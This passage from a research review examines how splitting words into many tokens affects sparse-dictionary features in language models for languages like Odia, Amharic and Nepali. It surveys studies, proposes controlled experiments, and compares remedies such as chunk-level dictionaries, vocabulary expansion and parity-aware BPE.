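Shared features dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 in the workshop paper, while the early layers in the transcoder study are mostly language-specific. The studies use different models and methods, but the choice of measure may also explain part of the difference. The transcoder study notes that an early feature for one token often fires on unrelated tokens in other languages. Such a feature looks more multilingual when researchers count all its firings than when they count only the strongest. Researchers could therefore mistake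 a fragment feature for a shared one.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian makes it possible to change the script while keeping the splitting almost constant. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features active at the last token of Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters. (Karne's test of feature labels used the same pair of scripts.) The two versions have the same words and meaning, and their token counts differ by only one or two on average, but the tokens themselves are different. Averaged over five Gemma 3 models, the Jaccard similarities were:

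| Sentences compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The similarity between versions of the same sentence in different scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, so these features depend on more than the tokens in the text.

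The script still makes a difference. If two sets of 100 features have a similarity of 0.58, they share about 73 features, so roughly a quarter change even though the meaning and the number of tokens hardly change. Someone comparing Amharic with English could mistake this effect of the script for an effect of splitting.

Verma and colleagues found much lower similarities when they romanized Hindi, but they looked only at features that favour particular languages, while Karne counted every active feature. Serbs also use both scripts routinely, so a model's training data is likely to include plenty of text in each, but much less in Ge'ez.

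Karne found almost no relationship between the difference in token counts and the similarity of the features (a correlation of 0.055), and concludes that tokenization doesn't explain the results. That conclusion is reasonable for Serbian, but a difference of one or two tokens is too small to show what happens when a word is split into nine. The reported p-value of 0.188 also implies about 570 data points, which suggests that the 30 sentence pairs appear repeatedly across models and layers, so the test has fewer independent cases than it seems.

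### The missing experiment

These comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Comparison | Splitting | Script | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic in models with 90% and 50% English | Same | Same | Different |
| Arabic and French in the balanced model | Different | Different | Similar |
| 61 languages in Tiny Aya | Different | Different | Different |
| Ten languages in Gemma 2 | Different | Different | Different |
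| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | Nearly the same | Different | Probably similar |
| Missing experiment | Different | Same | Same |

The simplest version of the missing experiment gives one trained model the same text twice, once with the usual tokens and once with smaller ones from the same vocabulary. Researchers have done this with English words to study how models assemble them. With Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3, they could repeat it in Hindi and check whether the same features fire at the ends of the same words. But a model rarely sees these unusual splits in training, so the test would probably exaggerate the harm of smaller tokens. It also can't make the splitting coarser in a language like Santali if the vocabulary lacks longer tokens for it.

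A more convincing experiment would train two models of the same design on the same text, with tokenizers that differ only in how finely they split one language. Regmi and colleagues built two Nepali tokenizers that would make a suitable pair. One produces 4.78 tokens per word and the other 1.58, and their tokenization of English should barely differ.

The researchers would have to decide what "the same data" means. If both models read the same text, the one with finer splitting processes about three times as many Nepali tokens and uses more computing power. If both process the same number of tokens, it reads only a third as much Nepali. Training a model for each case would separate the two effects. Let $Y(s, w)$ be how well a dictionary detects a set of concepts when the splitting is $s$ and the model has read $w$ words of Nepali. Then

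$$Y(\text{fine}, \tfrac{w}{3}) - Y(\text{coarse}, w) = \underbrace{Y(\text{fine}, w) - Y(\text{coarse}, w)}_{\text{splitting}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{fine}, \tfrac{w}{3}) - Y(\text{fine}, w)}_{\text{less text}}$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of splitting when the text is the same, and the second is the effect of having less text. The dictionaries need the same separation because their training data can also be matched by number of words or number of tokens.

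Each model would need dictionaries at several layers, and several dictionaries per layer to allow for differences between training runs. The researchers could then test a fixed list of concepts in the same Nepali sentences, looking for features at every fragment of a word and shortly after it. They should also train a simple classifier on the activation vectors. If finer splitting makes the features worse but leaves the classifier just as accurate, the model still represents the concepts and the dictionary is missing them. If both get worse, the model is probably failing to assemble the fragments into words.

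To compare splitting with the other two factors, the experiment could also vary the amount of Nepali in the data and the script, by romanizing the Nepali text. With two levels of each of the three factors, testing every combination requires eight models, as many as Harrasse and colleagues trained for the first version of their study. Because the letters-only rule doesn't split plain Latin text, the romanized versions need another way to produce fine splits, such as withholding merges.

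Nepali, at 4.78 tokens per word, is still split less finely than Amharic broken into single bytes. For Amharic, the researchers could train one tokenizer on a sample with almost no Amharic and another on a sample with plenty, then train a model with each on the same Amharic text. The first tokenizer would split ባቡር into as many as nine tokens and the second might keep it whole, while the script and training text would stay the same.

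## Changing the dictionary or the tokenizer

Researchers who want better features for a language whose words are split into many tokens can change what the dictionary trains on, how it treats token positions, or how the tokenizer splits text. Changing only the dictionary leaves both the model and the splitting as they were. A better tokenizer reduces the splitting, but the researchers are then studying a different model from the one they started with.

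### Choosing what the dictionary trains on

One remedy is to train the dictionary on more languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by comparing dictionaries trained only on English with dictionaries trained on several languages. All of them share a design and were trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The paper uses them to steer the models into writing in a chosen language. In Gemma, the multilingual dictionaries did better on every measure of output language and quality. The gains in Llama were smaller.

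This is only weak evidence about concepts such as "train". The researchers built each steering vector by averaging feature activations over all of a language's tokens, so features for the letters of a script could contribute as much as features for meanings.

The balance between languages matters too, since equal numbers of tokens give a heavily split language fewer words. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, needed a fair unit for comparing languages when they designed a tokenizer. They recommend translated text, which the token ratio also relies on. For a dictionary, this would mean giving each language $L$ a share of positions in proportion to its token ratio $R_L$:

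$$q_L = \frac{R_L}{\sum_K R_K}$$

where $K$ runs over all the languages. At Odia's ratio of about ten with Qwen3's tokenizer, a budget of 11 million positions would give Odia 10 million and English 1 million, with about the same content in each. An even split would leave Odia with a tenth as much content as English. Only the ratio requires translations, and a small set may be enough, since Foroutan and colleagues got similar results for their tokenizer with sets of 50 to 1,000 sentences.

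Balancing by content restores the number of examples but does not remove the competition from fragments. English features may get worse, because Odia now takes up ten elevenths of the positions. A low-resource language may also lack enough text to fill its share, and repeating sentences adds no new contexts.

Researchers could instead keep only the vector for the last fragment of each word. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives a six-word Odia sentence, meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state", that takes 99 tokens with Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer. Keeping one vector per word would leave six vectors. Fertility would then drop out of the dilution formula, because a million vectors would cover a million words in any language.

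This would also remove much of the competition from fragments for space in the dictionary. Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary contains no Odia tokens, so each character becomes three bytes, and the first is always E0. That byte fills about a third of the positions in the full text but never ends a word, so the dictionary would not need a feature that detects it. It could still learn features for the bytes that end words.

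Sampling last fragments helps only if the model has assembled the word by then. It discards any meaning that appears earlier in the word or a few tokens later, and the dictionary may work poorly at positions it never trained on. The tokens up to the last fragment also don't establish that the word is over, because a suffix could follow. Keeping the next position as well would help with this but would double the sample. The method reduces storage and dictionary training but not the computation needed to run the model, which must still process all 99 tokens.

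Finding the last fragment of each word also requires knowing where words end. Odia and Amharic mark word boundaries, but Thai, Khmer and Burmese are usually written without spaces between words. For these three languages, researchers would need a program to find the boundaries, and its errors would put the wrong positions in the sample. These advantages and drawbacks follow from how dictionaries are trained, and experiments are needed to measure how much the method improves real features.

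### Training on longer stretches of text

Wang and colleagues stopped using individual positions as training examples. Their chunk-level dictionaries, which they introduced in 2026, average the activation vectors over a chunk of text. For a chunk $A$ with $L_A$ tokens, the average is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{t=1}^{L_A} h_t^A$$

The Mean-Chunk version learns to reconstruct this average. Cross-Chunk learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk $B$ from the same document, and the reverse. Leaving out scaling and the term that revives inactive features, its loss is

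$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the dictionary's prediction. Neighbouring passages often share a subject but not their exact wording, so this loss should favour features for the subject. Joint-Chunk combines the two tasks.

The baselines were two token-level dictionaries, one using BatchTopK and one linking adjacent tokens. All five dictionaries had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens of the Pile, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B.

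Wang and colleagues then checked how many features respond to meaning rather than surface details. They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and examined ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain the firing. Only 17.2% of BatchTopK features passed, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. These percentages include any sampled features that rarely fire, so part of the gap could come from a difference in how many features each dictionary uses.

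They also tested whether the features could match two neighbouring passages that had few words in common. Cross-Chunk, which is trained on a similar task, ranked the right passage among its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level dictionary. Mean-Chunk was the dictionary that did so well at detecting backtracking without cue words, but the dictionary that links adjacent tokens did best on reasoning in its original wording.

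These dictionaries help with split words mainly because they average the activation vectors before discarding weak signals. Weak traces of a word at several fragments can then add up, whereas a token-level dictionary would set each one to zero.

But Wang and colleagues measured their chunks in tokens, from 32 to 512. The shortest holds about 25 words at a fertility of 1.3 and only four at a fertility of 8. Because the model processes each chunk separately, it has only those four words as context. If the meaning is present only at the last fragment of each word, averaging over the chunk also makes it about six times weaker at the higher fertility. Defining chunks by sentences would give the model more context but wouldn't fix this dilution. Averaging only the last fragments might fix it.

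*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) does measure chunks in words, with a limit of 400, but its dictionaries decompose vectors from LaBSE, a separate text encoder. The features therefore describe the text rather than what happens inside the model that wrote it.

A chunk-level feature also can't show which word made it fire. Such a feature may be adequate for finding documents about railways, but it doesn't show how the model represents the word ባቡር. None of Wang and colleagues' main experiments covers a low-resource language.

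### Linking neighbouring positions

Temporal dictionaries keep one vector per token but train on adjacent pairs. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* sets aside 20% of the features for information that should persist, such as the subject of a passage, and leaves the rest for details of the current token. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the added loss in one direction is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

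where $z$ contains the activations of the persistent features and $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss falls when these features agree between neighbours and differ from those of other pairs in the batch.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia-160m. Classifiers identified the subject of a passage more accurately from temporal dictionaries than from ordinary ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. The activations of a Matryoshka dictionary grouped tokens mostly by part of speech and hardly at all by subject, which supports the claim that ordinary dictionaries favour surface features.

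In heavily split text, most adjacent token pairs lie within a word. At a fertility of $F$, the share is $1 - 1/F$, or about 23% at a fertility of 1.3 and 88% at a fertility of 8. Linking these pairs might encourage a word's feature to fire on more of its fragments. But the first byte of ባቡር isn't enough to identify the word as "train", so there may be no shared meaning to link. The method seems better suited to the subject of a passage, which the model can already represent when a word begins.

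A dictionary trained on several languages could also reduce its loss just by recognizing the script. If most of the batch is English, a feature for Odia script is active on both of two neighbouring Odia tokens, which is enough to distinguish them from almost every other pair. Cross-Chunk has a similar weakness, because neighbouring chunks are usually in the same language. For temporal dictionaries, drawing the comparison pairs from the same language would remove this shortcut. The main experiments used mostly English text and no low-resource languages, so they don't show whether dictionaries learn the shortcut.

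### Adding tokens to a finished model

Vocabulary expansion adds tokens for a language to an existing model. Developers choose the new tokens, give each a starting vector (its embedding) and train the model to use them. Mehta and colleagues compared several ways to do this, mainly in Qwen3. Tokens2Words, from Kaplan and colleagues, adds whole words that the model can already assemble from fragments. FragMend also adds parts of words, such as the prefixes that the model assembles first.

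With a corpus of only 1,000 text sequences, FragMend found two to three times as many tokens to add as Tokens2Words. Token efficiency, the amount of text each token covers, improved by up to three times for low-resource languages such as Burmese. FragMend performed no worse than Tokens2Words for Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian.

The choice of tokens can greatly affect performance. Excluding tokens shorter than three characters raised accuracy on an Odia reading test from 49.0% to 62.5%. Choosing tokens by frequency, as BPE does, reduced token counts somewhat more than Tokens2Words did when the corpus was larger, but performance in some languages fell by more than 60%.

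FragMend takes little compute because it trains only the embeddings. But it depends on the model having already assembled the words or prefixes, so it helps least in languages where the model fails to assemble them. On the same reading test, the preferred version scored 63.0% in Odia, which Qwen3 supports, and 47.6% in Amharic, which it doesn't.

More training can help, though it may take a lot of compute. Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, added 32,000 tokens for eight Indian languages to an NVIDIA model, which cut average fertility from 3.55 to 2.18. They then trained the whole model on about 1.27 trillion more tokens, using 256 GPUs. The model's score on an Indian-language knowledge test rose from 40.6% to 53.5%, while its English MMLU score fell from 78.5% to 75.1%. Odia was in the training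 text but got no new tokens.

Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, worked on a much smaller scale. They added 30,000 tokens for Amharic and Tigrinya to XLM-R, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Fertility fell from 2.07 to 1.49 in Amharic and from 3.13 to 1.69 in Tigrinya. After further training on both languages, the results were mixed:

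| Task | Original XLM-R | Expanded model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names, Amharic (accuracy) | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Finding names, Tigrinya (accuracy) | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Answering questions, Amharic (F1) | 58.5% | 48.9% |
| Answering questions, Tigrinya (F1) | 27.9% | 9.8% |

The question-answering tests are small, with only 67 questions in Tigrinya, but the drops are large. Without the further training, the expanded vocabulary lowered accuracy at finding names from 94.6% to 87.6% on Tigrinya words that the original tokenizer splits more finely or can't represent. All the new tokens had started with the same vector, so at first the model couldn't tell them apart. Further training raised accuracy to 95.7%.

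Neither Benki and colleagues nor Teklehaymanot and colleagues gave the original model the same further training without the new tokens, so some or all of their gains could come from the extra text.

### Fairer merges for new models

Developers of a new model can avoid much of the problem when they build the tokenizer. Parity-aware BPE, the method that Foroutan and colleagues propose, changes how BPE chooses each merge. After $k-1$ merges it finds the language that is worst off:

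$$\ell^{*} = \arg\min_{\ell}\ \frac{\text{lines of translated text in } \ell}{\text{tokens needed for those lines}}$$

It then makes the most frequent merge in that language, however rare the language is in the whole sample. In the earlier toy sample, ordinary BPE used its first three merges on *the* and *then*. If each word counts as equal content, parity-aware BPE would use its first three on ሰላም and cut it from nine tokens to four.

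Foroutan and colleagues tested the method on 30 languages with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while the total number of tokens hardly changed. Token boundaries matched morpheme boundaries about as often as before, so the new tokens aren't necessarily more meaningful.

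They also trained 3-billion-parameter models using a hybrid version, which makes half of its merges the ordinary way. Average accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. The models did little better than guessing in some languages, including Bengali and Tamil, so the test could easily have missed real differences there.

A fairer choice of merges can't make up for a bad pre-tokenizer. Under the letters-only rule, Nepali would soon run out of useful merges but remain the worst-off language, so the method would keep choosing it. To prevent this, one version limits how often the method can choose the same language within a window of recent merges. That saves merges for other languages but leaves Nepali words split. Foroutan and colleagues did not train sparse dictionaries on their models, so any benefit for features is still an inference.

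### Why the old dictionary may no longer fit

A new tokenizer vocabulary changes the activation vectors that the dictionary must reconstruct. The Odia word ଭାଷା ("language") has four characters, including vowel signs, and takes twelve tokens if the tokenizer splits it into bytes. If developers make it a single token, one vector replaces twelve. Vectors later in the text also change, because the model uses earlier positions to compute them.

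How much of the old dictionary remains usable depends on what the developers trained. If they changed only the embeddings of the new tokens, English text without those tokens produces exactly the same vectors as before, so the features work on it as they did. Researchers still need to test the features again on Odia. Benki and colleagues trained every layer, so a dictionary for the original model would need a full check or retraining. The check should compare reconstruction error and the number of active features before and after the change, and test whether known features still activate on the same sentences.

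Developers may change more than they intended without noticing. In an early run, Benki and colleagues found that a routine training setting had altered embeddings they meant to keep fixed. The embeddings drifted by about 4%, and English scores fell almost to the level of guessing, while the training loss looked normal. Features from an old dictionary could easily mislead researchers studying such a model.

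Even a good new dictionary describes only the altered model. If a company uses the original model, finding an Odia feature for fraud in the altered one doesn't show that the company's model has one.

### Models that group bytes

Some models read bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary of words or fragments. They either process each byte separately or group neighbouring bytes into patches, with one vector per patch in the main layers. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, sets patch boundaries using a separate model's uncertainty about the next byte.

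*Scratchpad Patching* (2026) ranks such models by how well they predict text in 200 languages. The model that processes every byte separately had the best average rank, and the one with an ordinary tokenizer did poorly. The paper's method, which adds computation within patches, brought patch-based models closer to the byte model.

A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily easier to study with a sparse dictionary. If the model processes every byte, the dictionary receives a separate vector for each one, so even English words are split. Grouping bytes into patches would help if each patch covered a word. But if the model that sets the patch boundaries has seen little Odia, its predictions may be uncertain at many bytes, and it may cut Odia into short patches that would again split words. Foroutan and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to study how evenly these models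 handle different languages.

Developers can also convert an existing model with an ordinary tokenizer into a byte-level model, as *Bolmo* (2025) describes. Its converted model performs somewhat worse than the original, which the paper attributes largely to the additional training. A converted model would need its own dictionary, for the same reasons as a model with an expanded vocabulary.

### A fixed model and a small Odia corpus

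Suppose a researcher must study Llama 3.1 8B using a million words of Odia text. Shravan measured 16.78 tokens per Odia word with this model's tokenizer, so the text produces about 16.8 million token positions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need only 6.79 tokens per word, but the researcher can't switch models. The researcher also can't expand the vocabulary, because that would alter the model.

It makes sense to start with an existing dictionary. Qian and Scherrer used public ones for Llama and Qwen, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* offers multilingual ones for this model. The researcher should compare the dictionaries' reconstruction error on Odia and English, measuring it separately at last fragments and at other positions.

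Next, the researcher can choose a few dozen concepts and label Odia sentences that do and don't mention them. A simple classifier trained on the activation vectors would show whether the model represents each concept. It should cover several layers and include both the last fragment and the next few positions. Some of the sentences without the concept should contain words with the same final byte, so that a fragment feature can't pass the test. The results suggest what to do next:

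| Classifier | Public dictionary | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at every layer and position | Fails | Look for more labeled examples. If it still fails, a new dictionary probably won't help. |
| Works | Works | Use the existing feature, with a threshold set on Odia text. |
| Works | Fails | Adapt the dictionary to Odia. |

The researcher could adapt the dictionary by continuing to train it on the last fragments of Odia words, mixed with text in English and other languages. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 words has 100 examples in this corpus. It appears at one in 168,000 of all positions, but at one in 10,000 of the last fragments. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, learning the concept from Odia alone would take about 10,000 alive features when training on last fragments, compared with 168,000 when training on all positions.

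A million vectors are still too few to train a reliable dictionary from scratch. In Ghosh and colleagues' English experiments, even dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reproduced less than a third of the features from a much longer run. The researcher should therefore start from the public dictionary, repeat the adaptation several times with the data in a different order, and keep only the new features that reappear. They should also keep part of the labeled text out of training for a final test.

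A chunk-level dictionary needs even more text. At 15 words per sentence, the corpus has about 67,000 sentences, roughly one for each feature in Wang and colleagues' dictionaries. If the researcher only wants to detect a few concepts chosen in advance, the classifiers from the earlier test take less work and may well be more accurate. Adapting a dictionary is worth the work when the goal is to find concepts that nobody thought to label.
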